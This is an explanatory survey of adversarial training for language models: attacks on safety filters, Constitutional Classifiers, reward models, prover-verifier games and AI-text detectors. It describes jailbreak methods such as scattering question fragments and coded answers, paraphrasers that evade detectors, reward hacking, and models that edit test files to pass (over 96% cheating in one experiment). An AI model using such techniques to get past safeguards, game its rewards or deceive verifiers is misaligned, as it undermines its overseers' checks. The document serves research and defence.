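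Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text, and it is easy to underestimate how much more because most messages are harmless. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 messages are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of the rest. It blocks 95 harmful messages and 999 harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harmful messages it catches, is 95%, but its precision, the share of blocked messages that are harmful, is only 9%. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. This filter's F1 score is 16%.

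### People as the attackers

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) paid crowdworkers to attack a filter for offensive language. The researchers first trained the filter on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and it had an F1 score of 83% on new comments. The crowdworkers then wrote messages they considered offensive but hoped the filter would pass. They immediately saw how the filter classified each message, and had two tries to earn each of five points. After collecting 1,000 successful attacks, the researchers added nine harmless small-talk messages for each attack and retrained the filter on this mixture and the Wikipedia comments. The crowdworkers then attacked the new filter.

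Crowdworkers trying to beat the filter scored an average of 4.56 points out of 5 against the original version, 2.56 after one retraining and 1.6 after two. To check that the filter hadn't improved just because it had more data, Dinan and colleagues collected another 3,000 offensive messages from crowdworkers who had no filter to beat. A filter trained on these messages had an F1 score of 42% on test attacks from all three rounds, against 68% for the filter trained on attacks. About 18% of the ordinary offensive messages contained profanity, compared with 1% to 3% of the attacks, which used more negation and figurative language.

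The retrained filter also flagged more harmless comments. On the Wikipedia comments, three rounds of attacks and retraining raised recall from 82% to 86% but lowered precision from 85% to 71%, so the share of flagged comments that were harmless rose from 15% to 29%.

The filter also missed replies that were harmful only in context. Encouraging someone to go ahead, for example, is harmless in most conversations, but not if the person has just asked whether to hurt themselves. The first three rounds could not expose this weakness because the crowdworkers wrote single messages. When they could reply within a conversation instead, their average score rose again to 2.89. Letting the filter read the earlier conversation raised its F1 score on these replies from 59% to 66%.

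### A generator steered by the filter

A language model can write thousands of attacks in the time crowdworkers need for a few. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, used the language model GPT-3 to write statements about 13 minority groups. Existing filters often missed hate speech that contained no slurs, and flagged harmless sentences just because they mentioned a minority. The team gave GPT-3 a few example sentences, either all hateful or all neutral, and had it write another of the same kind.

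For some of the statements, a method called ALICE also used the scores of HateBERT, an existing filter, to choose each next word $w$:

$$\text{score}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log p_{\text{LM}}(w \mid \text{text so far}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log p_{\text{filter}}(\text{text so far} + w)$$

The first term is high for words that GPT-3 rates as likely. The second is high when HateBERT gives a high probability to the wrong label, which is "harmless" after hateful examples and "hateful" after neutral ones. Suppose GPT-3 gives two words probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and HateBERT's probabilities for the wrong label are 0.1 and 0.8. The products are 0.04 and 0.08, so ALICE ranks the second word higher, although GPT-3 alone would have ranked the first higher. Because ALICE is used with both hateful and neutral examples, it finds false alarms as well as missed hate speech.

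In a comparison of 250 statements, 26.4% of those written with ALICE fooled HateBERT, compared with 16.8% of those written without it. However, steering a sentence towards the label "harmless" can make it actually harmless. When GPT-3 started from hateful examples, human raters judged only 40% of the ALICE statements hateful, compared with 68% of the others. In a larger sample of about 9,000 statements, the ALICE figure was higher, at 67% compared with 58%. In both samples, many statements generated from hateful examples were not hateful, yet Hartvigsen and colleagues trained filters with each statement labelled according to its examples rather than the raters' judgements.

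ToxiGen is mainly a synthetic data set. Only 14,174 of its 274,186 statements, about 5%, come from ALICE, and the team did not run another round of attacks on the retrained filters. To test the effect of steering, they retrained HateBERT on equal numbers of ALICE and ordinary generated statements and measured its AUC on three collections written by people. AUC is the chance that a filter scores a random hateful text above a random harmless one, and guessing gives 0.5. HateBERT's AUC was between 0.47 and 0.60 before retraining, between 0.54 and 0.66 after training on ALICE statements, and between 0.59 and 0.65 after training on ordinary ones. Training on both sets together gave 0.66 to 0.71, but used twice as much data. A second filter scored 0.01 to 0.03 higher with ALICE statements than with ordinary ones. Steering made harder examples, but on text written by people it helped little more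 than ordinary generated text did.

### Redwood Research's attempt at very high reliability

A filter that guards against catastrophes has to miss almost nothing. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested how close adversarial training could bring a filter to that standard, using a harmless stand-in task. The team, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had a language model add one sentence to three-sentence excerpts from fan fiction. The filter had to reject any continuation that introduced an injury to a person or animal. Injuries included illness, death and anything else at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. After a rejection, the language model tried again, up to 100 times.

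The first filter learned from 166,210 labelled excerpts with continuations. Three rounds of attack followed, each of a different kind:

- Contractors wrote injurious passages by hand until the filter scored them below 5%, which gave 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3 paraphrased these passages, and the team kept only paraphrases that the filter accepted, which gave 12,514 more.
- Contractors rewrote passages with the help of software, which gave 4,904. The software highlighted the words that most affected the score, and a click on any word brought up plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower it.

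After each round, the team trained a new filter on all the data so far. They removed as many original examples as they added new ones, so that the filters' training data would differ in kind but not in amount.

They then set the final filter to reject any continuation to which it gave more than a 0.18% chance of being injurious. It also rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, but the language model could simply write another. Human raters preferred the filtered continuation to an unfiltered one 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. A chat filter cannot be this strict, because a user cannot simply replace a harmless question that it blocks.

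The test set contained 100,033 ordinary continuations, 2,447 of them injurious. The filter missed two of the injurious ones before any adversarial training and two after all three rounds. Adversarial training therefore made no measurable difference to ordinary failures, but the low threshold had already made them so rare that the test could not have detected a modest improvement.

Attacks became harder. Contractors using the software needed 13 minutes on average to find a failure in the first filter and 26 minutes in the last. Without the software, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44, although the second figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 31 to 67). The failures also seemed milder. Among ten failures from each filter, the worst from the first implied that a character had lost a hand, while the worst from the last only hinted that someone's father had died earlier. One researcher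 rated these examples without knowing which filter each had got past.

Redwood's researchers later said that their first public account of the project had been too positive. They said they had fallen well short of their goal, a filter that never failed as far as they could tell. After about 40 minutes with the rewriting software, one of them found a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies at once. The final filter gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious. The researchers suspected that the filter had partly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks, without getting better at recognising injuries.

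The researchers blamed several of their own choices. They had asked contractors to push the filter's score as low as possible, which rewarded borderline injuries over blatant ones. They had also updated the filter only once while collecting the software-assisted attacks, so contractors could reuse the same tricks. The filter was also too small to learn much from the attacks. They didn't regard the result as evidence against adversarial training in general, since better choices might have worked.

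### Generator and filter improving in turn

Ziegler and colleagues also tried to replace the contractors with a language model, but they had trouble judging its attacks. A model that could reliably tell which passages the filter had misjudged could itself be used as the filter. So they rewarded the attacking model for writing passages on which two filters disagreed. Often the filters disagreed because one had raised a false alarm, not because the other had missed an injury. The attacking model also underwent mode collapse, writing much the same passages again and again.

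DuoGuard, a filter from Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, avoids the need for a judge by starting from text that already has a label. The generator receives a labelled example and writes eight variations on it, in English, French, German or Spanish, with instructions to keep it harmful or harmless as before. The filter classifies the variations. Those it gets wrong go into its training data, and the developers retrain it from scratch. They also train the generator to prefer the variations that fooled the filter over those that did not. Then the next round begins. The two models play this game:

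$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x} \sim p_\phi}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x})\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_\phi \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

The generator $p_\phi$ is trained to write a text $\tilde{x}$ for which the filter $p_\theta$ gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. The last term penalises the generator for moving away from its original behaviour $p_{\text{ref}}$, and a larger $\beta$ makes this penalty stronger. Without the penalty, the generator could drift towards strange text that the filter misclassifies but that nobody would write.

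Deng and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $\beta$, the two players converge to a Nash equilibrium. Like the original proof for GANs, theirs assumes idealised players and does not apply to real networks. The labels can also be wrong. If a variation on a harmful text is harmless and the filter correctly passes it, the result is still scored as a success for the generator and a mistake for the filter. The developers added data filtering and had the model check its own output, which should catch some of these cases.

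DuoGuard averaged an F1 score of 74.9% on six English test sets, against 63.4% for LlamaGuard3, a filter sixteen times its size, though LlamaGuard3 did better on two of the six. DuoGuard also took 16 milliseconds per input, compared with LlamaGuard3's 59. The comparison with other filters doesn't isolate the effect of the adversarial loop, because DuoGuard was also trained on about two million existing examples. The scores from round to round are more informative about the loop. They rose most in Spanish and German, for which the original data was scarce, so the loop may have helped largely by supplying examples in those languages. All six test sets are fixed, so the results don't measure how DuoGuard would perform against an adaptive attack.

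### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's filters for its Claude models address the narrower danger of detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to most questions in one of these fields. Someone without expertise would need many reliable answers to build a weapon, so an attack that works on one question matters less.

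The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as ways to acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for each kind, and other programs translate, paraphrase and disguise them. One filter reads the user's prompt, and a second scores the chat model's answer as it is written and can stop the answer partway.

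Most of this training data is synthetic, and producing it doesn't require an attacker to search for the current filter's mistakes. Even in what Anthropic calls automated red teaming, a language model writes new attacks starting from descriptions of known techniques. The adversarial part came from people, since the developers changed the filters whenever they noticed a weakness. Sharma and colleagues had also tried training the chat model itself on successful attacks, but in early experiments its resistance did not reliably carry over, for example from ordinary text to code.

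The 2025 results come from two systems. The first was a prototype that Anthropic opened to outside attackers, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got the prototype to answer all ten target questions in even half the detail of an unprotected model. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was far too strict to deploy.

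The second system, limited to chemical weapons, was practical. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked 95% of a prepared set of attacks, compared with 14% for the same chat model without filters. The set included techniques left out of training, but it was fixed, and people had not spent thousands of hours attacking this system.

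*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how later attackers got past the paired filters. Some scattered pieces of a forbidden question through harmless material and had the chat model reassemble it. Others had the model answer in a code that seemed harmless when the filter checked the response without the prompt. The disguises also made the model less useful to the attacker, and two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. But the gap between those two scores suggests that a better disguise might reduce the model's performance less.

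The remedy, an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the prompt, resembles the one for conversations in 2019. This classifier was more robust than the paired filters but used 50% more computation, so the team added a first stage that needs less computation and passes only suspicious exchanges to the classifier. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computation but does not cause a refusal, so the threshold for flagging an exchange can be low. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that the chat model already computes. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

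Attackers tested each version with eight target questions. In the table, a break is serious if a single attack got answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Version | Computing cost relative to paired filters | Serious breaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
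| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final version clearly uses much less compute than the exchange classifier, about one-fortieth as much. The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. If the final version failed at the paired filters' rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious breaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The tests also differed in the chat models protected, the rewards offered and the questions used.

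Attackers found no universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. The bounty programme for the earlier two-stage version also produced no attack that drew out answers to all eight questions in comparable detail. However, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

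These filters, too, learned mainly from synthetic data. For one test, the team used only attacks by people whose attempts were not in the training data, which implies that some other attackers' attempts were. The team lists automated red teaming as a way to improve the training data in future.

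## Discriminators that score outputs during training

A developer can use a discriminator's score as a training reward, so that the chat model learns to produce outputs that score well. A filter, by contrast, can block harmful text but doesn't change the model. As in a GAN, the generator, here the chat model, is the model worth keeping. The main weakness of this method is that training raises the score, and an output can score well without being good.

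### Getting a training signal past discrete words

In a GAN for images, the discriminator's gradient shows how each pixel should change to make the image look more real, and the chain rule converts this into changes to the generator's parameters. This does not work directly for text, because a language model computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary and then draws one at random, and the chain rule cannot be applied through that draw. The gradient might indicate a small change to the vector that represents "cat", but usually no word corresponds to the new vector.

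Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, got round this with a policy gradient, a method from reinforcement learning. The generator writes a sentence, the discriminator $D$ scores it, and the program raises the probability of words that led to high scores:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log G_\theta(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}) \cdot Q(y_{1:t-1}, y_t)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the average score, $y_t$ is the word at position $t$, and $Q$ is the expected score of the finished sentence if the generator chooses that word. The formula uses only the gradient of the generator's probabilities, so the discriminator just has to output a number.

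The discriminator can judge only complete sentences. To estimate $Q$ for a word in the middle, the program has the generator finish the sentence several times and averages the discriminator's scores. If three completions after "The cat" score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the estimated value of choosing "cat" is 0.4.

Seventy experts on Chinese poetry judged whether each of 60 poems was written by a person. They attributed 54% of SeqGAN's poems to a person, compared with 42% of those from a model with ordinary training and 60% of the human-written poems. But when the generator was updated many times for each discriminator update, the discriminator fell behind and its scores became misleading.

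### Why text GANs lost

Ordinary training adjusts a language model to give the actual next word in real text a higher probability. The model is therefore never trained to continue its own, possibly faulty, sentences, as it must when generating text. Many researchers blamed this mismatch for poor output and hoped that GANs would fix it.

*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed that the apparent gains came largely from a loss of variety. The paper compared GANs with ordinary models at different temperatures. Lowering the temperature makes likely words even more likely, which produces cleaner but less varied text without retraining. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

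One of SeqGAN's tests used artificial data from a known source, so researchers could compute how probable each generated sequence was under that source. Four GANs had published scores between 6.91 and 8.74 (lower is better), while an ordinary model at a temperature of 0.4 scored 5.50. At a temperature near zero, the ordinary model scored 4.58 by repeating a single sequence, which shows that a test of quality alone can miss a complete lack of variety.

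Caccia and colleagues then measured quality and diversity together across a range of temperatures. The ordinary model beat the GANs trained by reinforcement learning across the whole range, even though the team ran 300 trials to find good settings for their own GAN and only 50 for the ordinary model. The GAN's text became much less varied as soon as adversarial training began. The best GANs had a lot of ordinary training first and then changed slowly. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) later narrowed the gap without any ordinary training. Its GAN produced text that was slightly more consistent overall than the ordinary model's, but less consistent from phrase to phrase.

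### Repetition and blandness

Language models trained in the ordinary way can produce text that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) call such text "degenerate" in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They had the language model GPT-2 continue thousands of passages and counted the continuations that ended with a phrase repeated at least three times. When the program always chose the most probable word, 73.7% of continuations ended this way, compared with 0.28% of human ones. Beam search, which tracks several probable candidates at once, still gave 28.9%. Each repetition made the next one more probable.

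Drawing words at random from the model's full distribution almost eliminated loops but made the text incoherent, because tens of thousands of unlikely words, each with a tiny probability, together get chosen fairly often. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. If three words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.16, and thousands of others share the remaining 0.04, then nucleus sampling with $p = 0.95$ draws only from those three. Nucleus sampling brought the repetition rate to 0.36%, close to the human figure, without a discriminator or retraining.

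Decoding only partly explains loops. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) found a strong correlation between loops and repetition in the training data, and *DharmaOCR* (2026) concludes that the problem has no single root cause.

A discriminator can correct faults that make generated text differ from human examples. If a stock phrase appears in 1% of human answers and 9% of generated ones, the ideal discriminator gives answers containing it a score of 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.09) = 0.1, and the generator learns to use it less. The discriminator has to keep learning because the overuse may not be apparent from a single answer. It may also miss false statements, because they can resemble human text as closely as true ones do.

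### Reward hacking and adversarial reward models

Chat models usually learn from a reward model, a discriminator that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $R(x,y)$, and its training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - R(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. A difference of 2, for instance, means an 88% chance that people prefer the first answer. The developer then trains the chat model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour.

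In a GAN, the discriminator learns from whatever the generator currently produces. A standard reward model stays fixed, so the chat model can drift towards answers unlike any the reward model was trained on, and the scores for these answers are the least reliable. The score then keeps rising while the quality of the answers stalls or falls, which is known as reward hacking.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, looked for such answers deliberately. They trained a language model to attack a target reward model $R_1$, with a second reward model $R_2$ as a stand-in for human judgement. Whenever an answer scored above the usual average on the target, the attacker received

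$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)$$

and otherwise it received a much lower reward. With $\lambda$ between 8 and 12, the attacker gained most from answers that the second model scored very badly. This helps to avoid the false alarms that had hampered a similar attempt by Ziegler and colleagues. In a simulation where a third model defined the true quality, 93% of attacks met a strict standard for success. Without the unequal weights, only 16% did.

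The attacks also worked on three leading public reward models. Human raters agreed that the reward model had scored the worse answer higher in 100%, 83% and 79% of the sampled pairs. A language model judge put the 83% figure at only 24%, perhaps because the attacks worked on it too. One reward model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

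Bukharin and colleagues paired each successful attack with an ordinary, above-average answer, labelled the attack as the worse of the two, and retrained the reward model from scratch with about 1,000 of these pairs added. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked, but this is modest evidence because the test used the same attack as the training. A better test is to use the new reward model to train a chat model. The chat model improved for two to three times as many steps before its quality declined, but its peak quality rose only slightly, so the main gain was stability.

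The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for standard training. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the results worse, probably because the attacks were too similar and the reward model overfitted to them. The method also cannot find answers that both reward models score too highly.

### Provers and verifiers

Sometimes a developer can check the final answer automatically but also wants people to be able to check the reasoning. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues studied this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution made more mistakes than with solutions from before the training.

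The remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover is then instructed to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earns a high reward when it convinces the verifier with a correct solution, and a sneaky prover earns one when it convinces the verifier with an incorrect solution. The next verifier trains on solutions from all earlier rounds, including the deceptive ones.

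By the end of training, people could check the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as solutions from before training, and the prover solved far more problems. It still solved fewer than the model rewarded for correctness alone, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The verifier also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by training new sneaky provers to attack it. In every round after the first, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted all of these attackers for 8,000 training steps.

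The game's results depended on the verifier's size relative to the prover's. With a verifier 10,000 times smaller than the prover, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose outputs were hard to read. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, perhaps because a sneaky prover of the same size can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. Poorly chosen settings might also explain both results.

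The exact reward also mattered. When it put correctness ahead of convincingness, the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers had settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. In another version, the prover was not assigned a helpful or sneaky role and only maximised the verifier's score. The verifier gained some robustness, but people in a small, partly flawed pilot study did not get better at checking the solutions. All these experiments used problems with known answers from one data set.

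### A discriminator alongside a correctness check

Newer work gives the discriminator a narrower job. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use an automatic test for correctness and a discriminator for everything the test overlooks. The discriminator trains alongside the generator and estimates the probability that an output came from a set of good examples. The reward is the product of the two:

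$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{output passes the test}] \times D(\text{output})$$

Suppose the reward is the test result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) multiplied by the discriminator's score. If a model passes the test by cheating and the discriminator scores the output 0.02, the reward is 0.02. An honest solution that the discriminator cannot tell from the examples gets 0.5. If the developer added the two numbers instead, cheating would get 1.02 and an honest failure at most 1, so a model that could not yet solve the problem would still do best by cheating.

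In one experiment, the model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle and return its solution together with the file that tests it, which it could edit to cheat. When passing the test was the only reward, models cheated in more than 96% of cases, even with a penalty for drifting from their original behaviour. That penalty applies word by word, and a cheating answer can share most of its words with an honest one. With the discriminator, cheating fell to 1% and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, although a tenth of the examples themselves contained cheating. Cheating spread briefly early in training, then fell, presumably because the discriminator had learned to recognise it, which a fixed discriminator could not have done.

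Correcting faulty programs gave a similar result. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the corrections stayed about as small as those of human programmers. A model rewarded only for passing tests rewrote whole programs. When the discriminator was the only reward, the corrections were small but accuracy did not improve, so the discriminator had learned the style of a good correction but not what makes one work.

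Instability remains the main practical difficulty. When the discriminator in a story-writing task read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the generator's stories swung between long and short. Giving the discriminator summaries of plot, style and tone made training steadier. Damani and colleagues say they reduced instability through engineering but did not eliminate it.

Other recent methods take similar precautions to keep either the generator or the discriminator from outpacing the other, the problem that SeqGAN had in 2016. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) trains a model to write answers that a discriminator cannot tell from those of a stronger model, and reports that training both of them before the adversarial game was crucial. *Ultra-Fast Language Generation via Discrete Diffusion Divergence Instruct* (2025) gives its discriminator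 a head start and limits the size of rewards and updates.

### Hiding an attribute from a discriminator

A discriminator can also score a model's internal representation. In adversarial debiasing, it tries to read a protected attribute, such as the race or gender of a text's author, and the model learns to make this impossible. If the attribute is truly absent from the representation, the model's decisions cannot depend on it. An encoder $h$ turns a text $x$ into a list of numbers, a classifier $c$ uses them to predict the label $y$, and an adversary $a$ uses them to predict the attribute $z$:

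$$\min_{h,\,c} \max_{a} \; \mathbb{E}\left[L(c(h(x)), y) - \lambda L(a(h(x)), z)\right]$$

Training updates the adversary to reduce its own loss, and the encoder to increase the adversary's loss while reducing the classifier's. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the encoder's two objectives.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained an encoder on tweets against an adversary that tried to predict a demographic attribute from the encoder's output. The adversary's accuracy fell to chance during training, but a new classifier trained on the frozen encoder's output still predicted the attribute well above chance. The encoder had learned to defeat one particular adversary while the information remained in its output. They advise against relying on adversarial training to remove sensitive information.

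### Detectors of machine-written text

In the last arrangement, the developer keeps the discriminator. Hu, Chen and Ho (2023), in *RADAR*, trained a detector of machine-written text against a paraphraser, because rewording such text had defeated most earlier detectors. The paraphraser rewrites machine-written passages and earns a reward equal to the probability the detector gives to human authorship. The detector then trains on human text $x_h$, machine text $x_m$ and the paraphrases $G(x_m)$:

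$$-\mathbb{E}\log D(x_h) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\log(1 - D(x_m)) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\log(1 - D(G(x_m)))$$

Each human passage comes with two machine-written ones, so Hu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 to weight human and machine-written text equally. The table gives the average AUC for telling machine-written text from human text.

| Machine text tested | RADAR | Best of six other detectors |
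|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.856 | 0.904 |
| Reworded by RADAR's own paraphraser | 0.922 | 0.820 |
| Reworded by GPT-3.5 | 0.857 | 0.651 |

RADAR lost some accuracy on unaltered text but gained a good deal on reworded text, including text reworded by a model not used in its training. It did less well when the human texts were essays by non-native English speakers, with an AUC of 0.763 against GPT-3.5's rewording. GPT-3.5 had no access to the detector, so this was not an adaptive attack. *ARB* (2026) describes a later system, GradEscape, which trains a paraphraser against a given detector, or against a copy built from the detector's outputs, and has evaded commercial detectors.

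Detectors in general have proved fragile. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested twelve detectors on more than six million generated texts and found them easy to fool, sometimes just by changing how the language model chose its words or by using an unfamiliar model. The effect of rewording depends on how thorough it is. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a light rewrite by a small language model made machine text easier to detect, because it added patterns typical of that model. A second, heavier rewrite cut one detector's success from 99.5% to 67.5%.

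Alterations can also make human writing look machine-made. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) sets each detector to flag 1% of unaltered human documents and then alters the documents. Inserting invisible characters made one simple detector flag 98% of the documents and Binoculars, a more sophisticated one, flag 62%. RADAR never flagged more than 3% under any of the eleven alterations. Adversarial training may have helped here too, although a detector can also keep false alarms low by missing a lot of machine text.

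Researchers disagree about what counts as a detector's mistake because they label paraphrased text differently. Hu and colleagues label a human text as machine-written once GPT-3.5 has reworded it, while *Attacking Only Half the Data* still labels a paraphrased human document as human. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) uses four authorship labels instead of two, and keeps a text's label the same if it is later paraphrased. It trains its detector on text from an existing paraphraser, which does not adapt as the detector improves.

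As of late 2026, detectors can do well on unaltered text from familiar models, but thorough rewriting still defeats many of them. Hu and colleagues advise confirming a detection in other ways before using it as evidence.

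## Training an attacker model and a defender model together

A developer can also train the chat model itself against an attacker, a second language model that writes requests meant to make the chat model misbehave. Both models learn from the results. The attacker has to try to cause two kinds of failure, harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests. If it tried to cause only harmful answers, the chat model could succeed by refusing every request.

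### From a fixed target to simultaneous training

In 2022 Perez, Huang and colleagues used one language model to find requests that drew harmful replies from another. In one of their methods, they trained the attacker by reinforcement learning and kept the target chat model fixed. An attacker trained this way learns to defeat one version of one model, and its attacks become outdated once the developer retrains that model.

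The next step was to train the two models in turn. In MART (2023), short for multi-round automatic red-teaming, the attacker writes requests, the defender answers them, and automatic scorers select training data for both. The attacker learns from the requests that worked, and the defender from its own safe and helpful answers, before the next round begins. PAD (2024) also trains both models in turn, and teaches the defender to recognise unsafe answers and explain what is wrong with them. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) separates the turns more strictly. According to *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), the method freezes one model while it fine-tunes the other, and retrains the defender from scratch in each of two rounds.

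When the attacker and defender train in turns, each can overfit to a fixed opponent that is about to change. Simultaneous training avoids this by having the attacker write new requests for the current defender at every step and then updating both models. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call their version Self-RedTeam in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*.

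### One round of Self-RedTeam

Self-RedTeam uses a single language model for both roles, and only the instructions determine which one it plays. Each round starts with a seed, a plain request from an existing data set. Half of the seeds are harmful, such as a request for a program that deletes government files. The other half look similar but are harmless, such as a request for a program that reads public government files.

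The attacker rewrites the seed. It has to disguise a harmful request without changing its purpose, or make a harmless request look suspicious while keeping it harmless. The defender then answers the rewritten request without seeing the seed. In both roles, the model first reasons in a passage that neither its opponent nor the judge can read. Half of the seeds go straight to the defender, so that it also practises on requests that haven't been rewritten.

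The judge is WildGuard, a classifier with seven billion parameters. It gives three yes-or-no labels: whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender gains a fixed amount for a harmless answer and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It gains a second amount for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses that amount for doing the opposite. The attacker's reward is the defender's with the sign reversed. If both amounts are 1, the rewards are:

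| Request | Defender's answer | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −2 | 2 |
| Harmless | Harmless and helpful | 2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

If half the requests are harmful, a defender that refuses everything averages 1 point, while one that refuses only the harmful ones averages 2. The rewards therefore discourage blanket refusal as long as the attacker keeps sending harmless requests.

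The attacker might change the kind of request it was given, so it earns an extra reward when the rewritten request has the same label as the seed. Both roles earn a reward for keeping their reasoning separate from their answer. The program then makes outputs with above-average rewards more probable, with a penalty for moving far from the model's original behaviour. Liu and colleagues found it critical to compute these averages separately for attacker and defender, because one model plays both roles and their rewards are opposed.

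### The safety theorem

The theory behind Self-RedTeam concerns a simpler game. The attacker sends a request $y_A$, the defender gives an answer $y_D$, and a reward model returns a score $r$ between −1 and 1. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker to lower it:

$$\min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(y_A, y_D)\right]$$

Here $\pi_A$ is the attacker's strategy and $\pi_D$ is the defender's. An unsafe answer scores −1 and a safe one scores zero or more. A refusal counts as safe but unhelpful, so it scores zero. Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender's answer to every possible request scores at least zero, so the reward model classifies every answer as safe.

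The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the players are at an equilibrium, but the defender gives an unsafe answer to some request. The attacker could send that request every time and keep the score at −1. Since the attacker cannot gain by changing its strategy at an equilibrium, the score must already be −1. But then the defender could raise the score to zero by refusing everything, so the players are not at an equilibrium.

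This argument assumes the defender gives one fixed answer to each request, but chat models usually sample their answers at random. For a defender that samples, the argument shows only that the average score on each request is not negative. Suppose the answer to some request is unsafe 10% of the time, scoring −1, and otherwise scores 0.5. The average is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.35. If the attacker can already hold the score at zero with other requests, it gains nothing by sending this one, and the defender gains nothing by improving an answer it never has to give. The two strategies can then form an equilibrium even though one in ten answers to that request is unsafe.

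Liu and colleagues point out that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training reaches one. The rewards for format and for keeping the seed's label also lie outside the zero-sum game, but Liu and colleagues treat them as approximations to rules that each player must follow, and say that the proof then applies unchanged. However, one of these rules forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests, while the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything. A repaired proof would need another safe strategy, such as refusing only harmful requests, and would have to assume that the defender can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

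### What Self-RedTeam achieved

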